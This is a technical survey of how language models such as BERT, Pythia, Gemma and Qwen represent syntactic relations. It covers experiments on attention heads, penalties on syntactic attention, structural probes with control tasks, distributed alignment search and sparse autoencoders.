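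In all three Pythia models that Aoyama and Wilcox studied, BLiMP accuracy rose straight after the syntactic heads appeared. The heads appeared at about 512 million tokens, which is around step 250 because Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step. At that point, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues tested still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. Syntactic heads therefore seem to form before the models learn subject-verb agreement. The timing does not visibly depend on model size, although Pythia's early checkpoints are so far apart that a difference of less than a factor of two could go unnoticed.

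### Penalising attention between related words

One change coming before another does not make it the cause. To test for a causal link, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* added a penalty to BERT's training objective:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

$$\gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual error in predicting hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend on $x_i$ according to an automatic parser. For each direction of a link, $\gamma$ takes the largest attention weight from any head. Training discourages attention between related words when $\lambda$ is positive and rewards it when $\lambda$ is negative.

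The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. Lower prediction error is better.

| Attention between related words | Prediction error | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

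Syntactic heads evidently help BERT learn grammar, but it learns a good deal without them. Guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalised model kept 0.17 of the ordinary model's 0.24 lead over guessing, or about 70%. The paper's conclusion that these heads are necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong. Having more syntactic attention than usual made the model much worse at predicting words and brought no gain on BLiMP, which fits the lack of correlation between alignment and BLiMP scores across ordinary runs.

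The penalty also affects more than syntax. Many syntactically related words are neighbours, so a model can lower the penalty by attending less to nearby words in general. This seems to have happened, since the nearest words no longer received most of the penalised model's attention, and it could explain some of the drop in BLiMP score. A good control would penalise the same number of unrelated word pairs at the same distances, but the paper does not report one. It acknowledges that the penalty may have acted on something closely tied to syntactic heads rather than on the heads themselves.

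However, BERT could still pass grammatical information through attention despite the penalty. It could spread the attention across heads. If eight heads each give a verb's subject a weight of 0.1, instead of one head giving it 0.8, the total attention is the same, but that direction's share of $\gamma$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1. BERT could also pass the information through a word in between. The penalty mainly removes strong, direct links in single heads. The experiment therefore makes BERT rely less on attention in the first sense, that no single head matches the relation, but it doesn't show how much grammatical information still travels through attention.

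### What BERT did instead

With the penalty, BERT's prediction error began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, well before the ordinary model's syntactic heads appeared. To find out what the penalised model was learning, the researchers hid one word in short passages of different lengths. The model improved first on the longest passages and only later on shorter ones. The researchers conclude that it relied on related meanings across a wide context rather than on local structure, much as a person might guess a missing word from the topic of a page.

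The attention patterns only partly support this. They depended less on distance, as expected. The paper says that attention still focused on a few words, but it also reports higher entropy than in the ordinary model, which would mean attention was more spread out.

The effect of the penalty depended on when it was lifted. Lifting it after 3,000 steps made the syntactic heads appear sooner and more sharply than usual. It also slightly improved word prediction, though the gain in prediction was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting it around step 6,000, in the middle of the early improvement, produced the worst models on all the measures. When the researchers lifted it much later, the usual jump in alignment never came, even though the training objective no longer penalized it.

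Whether a model develops syntactic heads can depend on what it learned first as well as on its capacity. This complicates comparisons between finished models of different sizes, because a small difference in early training could also leave them with different heads.

### The same penalty in a decoder

Aoyama and Wilcox used a version of the penalty to train two-layer GPT-2 models on up to 10 billion tokens. Alignment rose briefly and then fell to almost zero with $\lambda = 0.001$, and hardly rose at all with $\lambda = 0.01$. From the point at which syntactic heads normally form, models with stronger penalties had lower BLiMP accuracy, and the ordinary model did best.

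This is the only direct evidence here that suppressing syntactic heads harms a decoder's grammar, and it comes from models far smaller than any in practical use. It has the same weakness as the BERT experiment, and the weakness is even clearer here. Even a previous-token head matches many dependencies by accident, so an alignment score near zero means that the penalty also removed ordinary local attention.

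They also removed heads one at a time, at checkpoints around the time when specialised heads form, to explain a pattern in reading times rather than to test grammar. A model's word probabilities predict human reading times increasingly well up to a point in training, about 2 billion tokens in Pythia, and less well after that. If specialised heads caused the decline, removing them should restore the fit. Across five models, five checkpoints and four collections of reading times, they calculated 200 correlations between the effect of removing a head and either how syntactic the head was or how prone it was to copying repeated text. More than half were not significant, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Removing syntactic heads tended to improve the fit in GPT-2 but worsen it in Pythia.

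By contrast, penalising syntactic attention during training usually improved the fit to reading times. The heads may therefore matter more for how their formation affects later learning than for what any one head does directly. The leading head for agreement in Pythia 1B also changed long after the model had mastered the task, so the heads that appear early are not necessarily the ones that matter at the end.

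### How much text syntactic heads need

The runs described so far vary training time, but Catteau and colleagues varied the amount of text. Their small BERT hardly formed syntactic heads when the dataset was below a certain range of sizes. The five runs differed most from each other near that range.

This threshold may partly reflect how long each model had trained when it was evaluated. The researchers evaluated each model at the point where it did best on text outside its training set. A model with little data soon starts to memorise it, so it may reach that point early, before syntactic heads would have appeared. The paper proposes repeating the experiment with models trained to convergence.

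To show that a shortage of data alone can prevent specialisation, the paper analyses a much simpler attention layer. Each input has $L$ tokens, and each token is a list of $D$ random numbers. One token also carries a signal,

$$\hat{k} = \frac{\sqrt{\nu_1}\,k_1^* \pm \sqrt{\nu_2}\,k_2^*}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $k_1^*$ and $k_2^*$ are fixed directions, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set their strengths, and the sign varies at random from one input to the next. The layer has to find this token and return it. With two heads, its output is

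$$f(X) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Xk_h}{\sqrt{D}}\right)^{\!\top}\! X$$

A head can always use the first direction, but one tuned to a positive second direction does badly when the sign is negative, so the best solution assigns one head to each sign. With $N$ training examples, the heads learn the second direction, one for each sign, only when the ratio $N/D$ exceeds a critical value. In the limit of very large $N$ and $D$, the error curve has a true kink at this value, whereas the BERT curves only look steep.

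The heads also learn the strongest part of the signal first when its parts differ in strength, and they need more data for each weaker part. By analogy, language models might need more text to learn rare or subtle relations than common ones, but the BERT experiment gives only an overall score, so it can't show whether they do. When the training objective only weakly constrains the weights, heads can become different by fitting noise, so two heads with distinct attention patterns need not have useful roles.

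These results do not isolate the effect of model size. The threshold depends on $N/D$, and increasing $D$ makes the layer bigger, but it also lengthens the data vectors and so changes the task. The theory does not predict what happens when a larger model is given the same text, and the paper leaves that experiment to later work.

### Giving the model a parse

If syntactic heads help, supplying the syntax directly might help more. Riaz, Kim and Surdeanu (2026), in *Beyond Sequence Order*, ran a parser over the text and gave each word coarse tags that indicate the direction of its governing word, without naming the relation. In three BERT-like encoders, they added the tags to the input vectors. In a decoder called Transformer-XL, they used them to adjust attention. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ in this model has a part for content, $C_{ij}$, and a part for distance, $P_{ij}$, and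 the tags rescale the second:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = C_{ij} + (1 + c_{ij})\,P_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the tag at $j$.

The decoder's score on SyntaxGym, which compares probabilities only at the critical words, rose from 73.1 to 80.6. On BLiMP, which compares whole sentences, it fell from 75.3 to 74.0. The encoders, ModernBERT among them, gained 1.0 to 1.5 points on BLiMP, but ModernBERT's rise from 49.9% to 51.1% left it barely better than guessing.

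The SyntaxGym gain is probably inflated. It comes from the best of four closely related versions, and the other three scored between 75.1 and 78.8. The parser also tags the complete sentence before the decoder starts, so the tag on an early word can reflect words the decoder has not yet predicted. This leak of information about later words may also account for some of the fall in perplexity, from 18.6 to 17.0.

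Riaz and colleagues then checked whether the tags changed attention between verbs and objects. For each model, they inspected 20 sentences from a BLiMP set that tests which verbs can take an object. They chose sentences that the tagged model got right and the untagged one got wrong. Attention from verb to object was higher with tags in 90% of cases for the encoder RoBERTa and 85% for ModernBERT, but only 55% for the decoder. The researchers suggest that the decoder sends more of its syntactic knowledge beyond attention, towards the processing of meaning.

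There are simpler explanations. Eleven cases out of 20 is about what chance would produce. A verb in a decoder cannot attend to an object that comes later, so the measurement presumably uses attention from the object back to the verb, which happens after the model has already predicted the object. The averages cover only the middle layers of the encoders but all 16 layers of the decoder, which could hide a change in a few decoder layers.

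The decoder's tags enter the network only through the attention scores. Apart from what the model learned in training by having to predict the tags, any benefit at test time must therefore come through attention. It may involve other pairs of words, or a few heads whose effect doesn't show up in the average.

### Writing the tree into the text

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way to supply syntax, in larger models. Its training text included the phrase structure as labelled brackets, so that "Cats chase mice" became "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)". The model learns to predict the brackets along with the words. The brackets show how words group into phrases rather than labelling the dependencies between words, but they contain much of the same information.

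Earlier models of this type also restricted attention to follow the tree. In one design, a closing bracket attends only to the parts of its own phrase, and later words can then reach the phrase only through that bracket. Wang and colleagues compared 12 configurations at 100 million parameters, including one without brackets, and eight of them at 500 million. They could thus test the restriction on its own, with identical bracketed text:

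| Size | Attention | BLiMP | SyntaxGym suites | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | Ordinary | 81.46 | 79.47 | 23.03 |
| 100M | Restricted by the tree | 83.28 | 79.19 | 20.15 |
| 500M | Ordinary | 83.72 | 80.68 | 23.59 |
| 500M | Restricted by the tree | 83.32 | 79.55 | 20.67 |

Ordinary attention was clearly better for writing summaries and about as good for grammar, with one exception on BLiMP at the smaller size. When the text includes brackets, attention learns to use them without being forced to follow the tree. The positions of the brackets matter, though. With the brackets shuffled among the words, the 100-million-parameter model scored 67.77 on BLiMP, below the 70.77 it reached without brackets.

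At a billion parameters, they trained only models with ordinary attention. The next table compares plain text with singly bracketed text:

| Size | Training text, in tokens | BLiMP, plain | BLiMP, bracketed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 10.1 billion, news with many repeats | 70.77 | 80.95 | 10.18 |
| 500M | 0.8 billion, news | 72.31 | 82.76 | 10.45 |
| 1B | about 100 billion, educational web pages | 79.65 | 81.79 | 2.14 |

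The lead shrinks because the plain model catches up while the bracketed model stays about the same. Brackets also lost their clear advantage on general tasks, such as answering science questions. The best bracketed model averaged 55.88%, compared with 55.80% for a model that received two meaningless "pause" tokens after each word and 53.20% for plain text. Much of the benefit on these tasks may therefore come from having extra positions for computation. The bracketed model still did slightly better on grammar, scoring 81.79 on BLiMP against 80.83 for the better of the two pause models.

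The agreement results come closer to measuring a single relation. In the SyntaxGym suites, brackets raised the 500-million-parameter model's agreement score from 64.91% to 75.44%. At a billion parameters, the plain model scored slightly higher, with 87.72% against 85.96%. These percentages are consistent with a 57-item test, so the differences would be six items for the smaller model and one for the larger. Still, there is no sign that the larger model needs brackets for agreement.

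Not all of this can be credited to model size. Between the second and third rows of the table, the number of parameters doubles, but the amount of text grows about 125 times, and its source and the tokeniser also change. Between the first and second rows, the model becomes five times larger but is trained on far less text, and the lead stays the same. If anything, the pattern suggests that the cause is data rather than parameters, and Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between their settings do not isolate the effect of scale.

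### Learned or no longer needed

If a controlled experiment confirmed that built-in syntax helps larger models less, the result could have two explanations. Larger models might learn the structure themselves, making the brackets redundant. Or they might need the structure less, because they can choose the right sentence from word statistics and meaning. A shrinking lead on BLiMP for models with built-in syntax would be equally likely under either explanation.

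A penalty on attention between related words could show whether larger models learn syntactic structure themselves or need it less. Researchers would train models of several sizes on the same text under three conditions: plain text, bracketed text, and plain text with the penalty. Both explanations predict that the gain from brackets will shrink with size. The harm from the penalty should stay as large or grow if larger models learn the structure themselves, but shrink if they need it less. For example, suppose the gain from brackets falls from 10 points to 2 as size increases. Harm that stays at 7 points would suggest that larger models learn the structure themselves, while harm that falls from 7 points to 1 would suggest that they need it less.

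The experiment would need a control that the BERT study lacked, in which the penalty applies to attention between unrelated words at matching distances. It would also need to check how the penalised models still link the related words, because the penalty might harm a larger model less only because that model spreads the link over more heads or relays it through other words. Researchers could test for relaying by blocking all direct attention between the two words in the trained models, and for spreading by removing heads in groups.

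So far, researchers have measured the harm from the penalty only in BERT-base and two-layer versions of GPT-2. The Pythia results slightly support the idea that models learn the structure themselves, since syntactic heads appeared when expected at all three sizes. However, the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

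## Finding syntactic relations in the residual stream

Even if no attention head in a large model visibly tracks subjects or obliques, the model may still represent these relations in the residual stream, the running vector at each word. Researchers look for them by training a small model, called a probe, to predict the relation from the vectors, or by changing part of a vector and measuring whether the language model's prediction changes.

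### Distances that match a parse tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees in the vectors of BERT and of ELMo, an older model built on LSTMs. They trained a linear map $B$ so that the squared distance between two mapped word vectors would approximate the number of links between the words in the tree. For words $i$ and $j$ with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, this distance is

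$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

If $d_T$ is the true number of links and $|s|$ the length of sentence $s$, training minimises

$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

In "The key to the cabinets", for example, "cabinets" has a direct link to "key" and another to "to". "Key" and "to" are therefore two links apart, although they are next to each other in the sentence. Suppose each vector has three entries and $B$ keeps only the first two:

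| Word | Vector | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| key | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
| cabinets | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| to | (0, 1, 4) | (0, 1) |

Before the map, the squared distances are 17 between "key" and "cabinets", 10 between "cabinets" and "to", and 3 between "key" and "to", so the neighbouring words "key" and "to" are closest. After the map, they are 1, 1 and 2 respectively, which match the distances in the tree. The two links here are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared distances along a path add up. This may be why squared distances worked better than plain ones in Hewitt and Manning's experiments.

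To recover a tree, they computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of the true links it contained, ignoring direction:

| Vectors | True links found (%) |
|---|---|
| None; every word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 |
| The same, after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 |
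| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The best single attention head in BERT-base found only 34.5% of governing words in Clark and colleagues' test. That test also required the right direction for each relation, so the comparison is rough, but BERT's vectors clearly contain much more of the tree than any one head's attention shows. The tree also fits in few dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024, but letting $B$ map to more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

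*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, applies the probe to sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. In BERT-large, the probe still places the subject and verb close together, even when they disagree in number, so it probably isn't just pairing words that agree in number.

### Control tasks

A probe can succeed because the vectors represent syntax, or because it has learned the task itself from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separate these by training the same kind of probe on a task with no linguistic content. For parts of speech, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. For dependencies, they give each word one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe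 can learn these tasks only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer labelled 97.2% of parts of speech correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. On dependencies, the probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the control task's random rules (93.0%) than on the real links (92.3%).

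Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may be because word identities are easier to recover there.

The same problem affects comparisons between model sizes, because wider vectors give a probe more parameters. A structural probe that maps to 64 dimensions has about 49,000 parameters for Pythia 160M and 262,000 for Pythia 6.9B. Without a control task, a higher score for the larger model could be due only to the probe's extra parameters.

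Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. A vector may contain a grammatical feature that no later component reads, or that later components use for something else.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical performance

If models relied on the trees that probes recover, we might expect models with more accurate probes to do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them decoders. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model, chose the best layer, and compared the probes' accuracy on BLiMP's acceptable sentences with the model's BLiMP score.

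Overall, models' parsing accuracy under a probe was not significantly related to their BLiMP scores. With the structural probe, models with parsing accuracy 10 percentage points higher scored an average of 1.3 points higher on BLiMP ($p = 0.117$), and parsing accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in scores between models. With a probe that predicts each word's governing word, the slope was zero. The slopes for subject-verb agreement and filler-gap relations were slightly negative and far from significant.

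The one exception was anaphor agreement, the match between a reflexive such as "himself" and the noun it refers to. Two of the three probes significantly predicted performance on it. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover the word similarities in an older set of context-free word vectors, a task unrelated to sentence structure. This probe significantly predicted performance on irregular verb forms, so an isolated correlation with one BLiMP category is weak evidence.

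They also checked whether the probe found the individual link that matters in a sentence, such as the one between subject and verb, using two difficult sets of agreement sentences and two of filler-gap sentences. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of sentences. If the two were unrelated and each succeeded half the time, this would happen on 50% of sentences.

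The trees could still be relevant to grammar despite these results. The $p$-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 3.0 BLiMP points for every 10 points of parsing accuracy, so 32 models are too few to exclude a modest relationship. A probe's overall score also covers many links that have no bearing on a given minimal pair. And in a decoder, both the probe and the alignment score detect the subject link only after the model has predicted the verb's form. But a rise or fall in probe score with model size is clearly a poor guide to how well the larger model handles grammar.

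### Distributed alignment search

Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether a model uses it. Activation patching swaps a component's whole activity between two sentences, but a feature may be spread over many neurons that also represent other things. To handle this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method rotates the activation vector, swaps only some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis.

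Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons mix the inputs:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we want to change only the first input to 1 by copying activity from a run in which both are 1. Copying the first neuron gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still outputs "false". But if we rotate the two values by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is $x_1$. Copying that coordinate instead and rotating back gives $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$, so the network outputs "true".

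In a language model, the right rotation isn't known in advance, so the method learns it. Studies of syntax usually look for a single direction $a$ of length 1. If $f(b)$ and $f(s)$ are the vectors at the same place for the base and source sentences, the altered vector is

$$f^*(b,s) = f(b) + \big(a\cdot f(s) - a\cdot f(b)\big)\,a$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $a$ until the model, given the base sentence, predicts the source sentence's next word $y_s$:

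$$\min_a\; -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_{f\leftarrow f^*}(y_s\mid b)$$

Given the pair "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", a successful direction makes the model predict "are" after the first phrase. Yao and colleagues used this method to find the single direction that carries most of the number signal in one head of Pythia 1B.

### CausalGym across sizes of Pythia

Arora and colleagues compared distributed alignment search with six other ways of finding a direction, on 29 grammatical tasks and nine sizes of Pythia. They measured the effect of the exchange as a log-odds ratio, took the largest effect at any word position in each layer, and averaged these values over the layers.

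They adapted control tasks to this setting by replacing the correct next words with "dog" and "give". If "he" and "she" were the right words, the method had to find a direction that made the model say "dog" in one case and "give" in the other. No grammatical mechanism could support this, so success on the control reflects the flexibility of the method. Selectivity is again the difference between the real task and the control. The table compares the method with an ordinary linear probe, whose learned direction they exchanged in the same way:

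| Model | Task accuracy | Search: effect | Search: selectivity | Probe: effect | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 62% | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Pythia 160M | 82% | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| Pythia 410M | 86% | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| Pythia 1B | 86% | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 88% | 9.58 | 2.99 | 3.48 | 4.08 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 88% | 8.88 | 2.57 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
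| Pythia 6.9B | 89% | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

(The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because an exchange can push the control words in the wrong direction.)

Up to 410 million parameters, the effects and the models' accuracy grow together. Beyond that size, the effects show no clear trend, but the selectivity of distributed alignment search falls steadily. This fall probably reflects the method more than it reflects grammar in larger models. The search fits one number for each entry of the residual stream, which widens from 1,024 entries in Pythia 410M to 4,096 in Pythia 6.9B, while the training set stays at 400 examples. The linear probe, which does not train on the model's predictions, loses much less selectivity.

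The raw effect can be misleading, as a result from the smallest model shows. Pythia 14M chose correctly between "ever" and "never" in only 38% of sentences such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has ever", worse than guessing. Exchanging the whole vector between the two sentences had almost no effect (0.10), but exchanging only the component along the learned direction had an effect of 5.50. An exchange along one direction can produce a vector that neither sentence would produce, and the model may respond strongly to it even if it never uses that direction in ordinary text.

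The steady effects in larger models also do not show how much attention contributes. Arora and colleagues point out that any information that affects the prediction must be in the residual stream at some position in every layer. A model that solves the task should therefore pass this test regardless of how many heads moved the information.

The positions where the exchange works best are more informative. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", "No" allows the next word to be "any". In Pythia 1B, the best position shifts to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Attention heads must therefore be relaying the negation in several steps.

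The model adds these intermediate steps during training. At training step 1,000, the information seems to go straight to the last word. By step 2,000, it also passes through "has", and by step 3,000, through "that" as well. In sentences with a distant gap, it passes through the main verb only after step 10,000. Distributed alignment search found some effect even in the untrained model, but the linear probe mostly identified the same positions. During training, a model can therefore come to depend less on a direct link between two words while still moving all the information through attention.

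### New words and sentence patterns

Kumon and Yanaka found that the learned directions depend heavily on the training sentences. For each filler-gap construction, they learned directions in Pythia 1B from the other constructions and tested them on two sets of sentences. One set used the same vocabulary and templates as the training sentences, and the other used entirely different words and a second template. The directions did not generalise to the second set, while activation patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both. Changing the learning rate or the number of training steps made little difference. The second set changed both the words and the template, so it is unclear which change caused the failure.

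When Kumon and Yanaka applied distributed alignment search to the combined attention output of each layer, they found smaller effects than with patching, especially in the early and middle layers. A researcher who used only distributed alignment search would have given too much weight to the later layers and might have missed the heads in layers 7 and 9 that move information about the filler. The two methods gave more similar results for individual heads, although the learned directions still did worse on new sentences.

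This weakens an earlier comparison of model sizes. Boguraev and colleagues used the same method and found no decline in the effect for filler-gap relations from Pythia 1.4B to Pythia 6.9B, but Kumon and Yanaka note that some of the next words in those tests also occurred in training. If wider models overfit more, the score could stay stable even if the real effect declined.

### Clause boundaries in models up to 27 billion parameters

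Probes can also be tested on distinctions that their training labels don't contain. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, did this with 13 decoders from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained a structural probe for every layer on the English Web Treebank and then measured distances in 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

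- **Bare:** "What did they see her paint?"
- **Infinitival:** "What did they expect her to paint?"
- **Finite:** "What did they think she painted?"

In Universal Dependencies, the embedded subject ("her" or "she") is one link from its verb and two links from "what" in all three questions. Noam Chomsky's minimalist theory of grammar distinguishes the three. It holds that speakers build sentences in stages called phases, and that most of a phase becomes inaccessible once the phase is complete. "What" crosses one phase boundary on its way to the front of the sentence in the bare question, two in the infinitival and three in the finite.

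For each layer, Chen and Chin estimated how much the probe distance $d$ in the other two questions differs from the distance in the bare one:

$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{fin}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{finite}] + \beta_{\text{inf}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{infinitival}] + \varepsilon$$

In all 13 models, the embedded subject and its verb were closer together in the finite question than in the bare one, and further apart in the infinitival question. The differences were usually 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of 2 to 3. The word "to" comes between the subject and verb only in the infinitival question, which could explain the larger distance there but not the smaller distance in the finite question.

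The finite question also has a tensed verb and "she" instead of "her". To rule out these differences in wording as the explanation, Chen and Chin left the text unchanged and replaced only the vector at the main verb, for example swapping the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". The swap can go in either direction, and each time the theory predicts that the subject's distance from "what" and its distance from its own verb will change in opposite ways. All four predicted changes appeared in 8 of the 13 models.

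The table shows how results vary with size in the two families with four models each. The first two columns are medians over the layers with a significant effect. The third is the difference between the infinitival and finite distances when the main verb is "expect" in both questions.

| Model | Finite | Infinitival | Difference, same verb | Predicted changes after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
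| Gemma 3 1B | −0.16 | +0.15 | 0.21 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.15 | +0.24 | 0.22 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.21 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.18 | +0.16 | 0.20 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.18 | +0.23 | 0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.18 | +0.21 | 0.29 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.19 | +0.10 | 0.27 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.29 | +0.08 | 0.29 | 4 of 4 |

Gemma 3 shows no steady change with size. In Qwen3, the infinitival effect shrinks from 0.23 to 0.08 as size increases, while the finite effect becomes more negative. The difference between the two clause types hardly changes when the main verb is the same, so larger models probably don't distinguish the clauses less. Both effects are relative to the bare question, so an increase in the bare question's distance would lower both. With only four models in the family, the pattern could also be chance.

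The evidence for phases is weaker than the evidence for a difference between clause types. Phase theory describes how speakers build sentences and doesn't specify distances between vectors, so Chen and Chin add the assumption that words in the same completed phase have more similar vectors. In the finite clause, one phase boundary should increase the distance between the subject and verb while a larger shared phase should reduce it, and the theory doesn't specify which effect is stronger. Chen and Chin present phases as one possible account. They also measured the effect of the swap on probe distances rather than on the model's next word, so the model's predictions may not depend on this structure.

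The swap shows that attention still matters in these models. Replacing the vector at "expect" changed the vectors at later words, which can only happen through attention. The effect appeared at every size up to 27 billion parameters, but the experiment doesn't identify which attention heads are involved or how many.

### Where the information came from

Suppose a probe finds the grammatical number of "key" in the vector at "cabinets", in a large model where no head attends strongly from "cabinets" to "key". Attention must still have carried the number to "cabinets" in some earlier layer, perhaps through the words in between, so the finding doesn't show that the model has stopped using attention for the relation and relies on the vectors instead.

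Neither probes nor distributed alignment search can show which components did this, because both work on the sum of everything that the components have added. For a direction $a$ that represents number, the value at position $t$ is

$$a\cdot x_t = a\cdot e_t + \sum_{\text{heads}} a\cdot o_{h,t} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} a\cdot m_{l,t}$$

where $e_t$ is the starting vector and $o_{h,t}$ and $m_{l,t}$ are the outputs of the heads and MLP blocks so far. A value of 4 could come from one head that adds 4, from eight heads that add 0.5 each, or from a head that adds 1 and an MLP block that amplifies it by adding 3. The vector is the same along this direction in all three cases.

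Once researchers have a reliable direction, they can calculate each term separately. This would show whether more heads contribute directly in larger models, but it would measure only direct effects, so it would assign three quarters of the credit to the MLP block in the third case. Researchers could avoid dividing the credit by comparing the positions where an exchange works, layer by layer, in several sizes of one model family. This comparison could show whether the subject's number reaches the last word relatively earlier in larger models, or passes through more words on the way.

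## Tracing a relation through neurons and learned features

Once attention has carried "singular" from "key" to "cabinets", other components have to turn it into a preference for "is". Yao and colleagues found such components in Pythia 1B by ranking individual neurons with relevance patching, which produced a circuit of one head and 18 neurons. Other researchers have looked for better units than neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

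### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few recurring parts. Its input $x$ is the vector at one place in the model and one token, such as the output of an MLP block at "keys". The first half of the network, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

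ReLU sets negative entries to zero. After training, nearly all the entries are zero for any given token, and this list is the sparse code. The second half rebuilds the vector from the few entries that remain:

$$x = \underbrace{\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b}_{\text{reconstruction } \hat{x}} + \underbrace{\epsilon(x)}_{\text{error}}$$

Training keeps the error small while penalising codes with large entries or many nonzero ones. A feature is one entry of the code together with the direction $v_i$ it contributes.

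For example, suppose the vector at "keys" is (2.1, 0.9), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The code might be (2, 1, 0), which gives a reconstruction of (2, 1) and an error of (0.1, −0.1). If the first feature is active mainly on plural nouns and the second mainly on subjects, a researcher can describe the vector as "plural noun, subject", which they could not do from its two raw numbers alone.

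People, or another language model, label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. The autoencoder receives no grammatical annotation, so it may not learn a feature for a relation such as nsubj.

### Ranking features with gradients

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues used autoencoders to study agreement in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They attached one to every attention output, every MLP output and the residual stream after every layer. In Pythia, each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as its input vector has entries, for a total of more than 600,000 features at every token. That is far too many to patch one at a time.

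The quantity they wanted was the indirect effect of each feature $a$. If $m$ is the log ratio between the probabilities of "are" and "is", this is how much $m$ changes when the feature takes the value it has on the partner sentence:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

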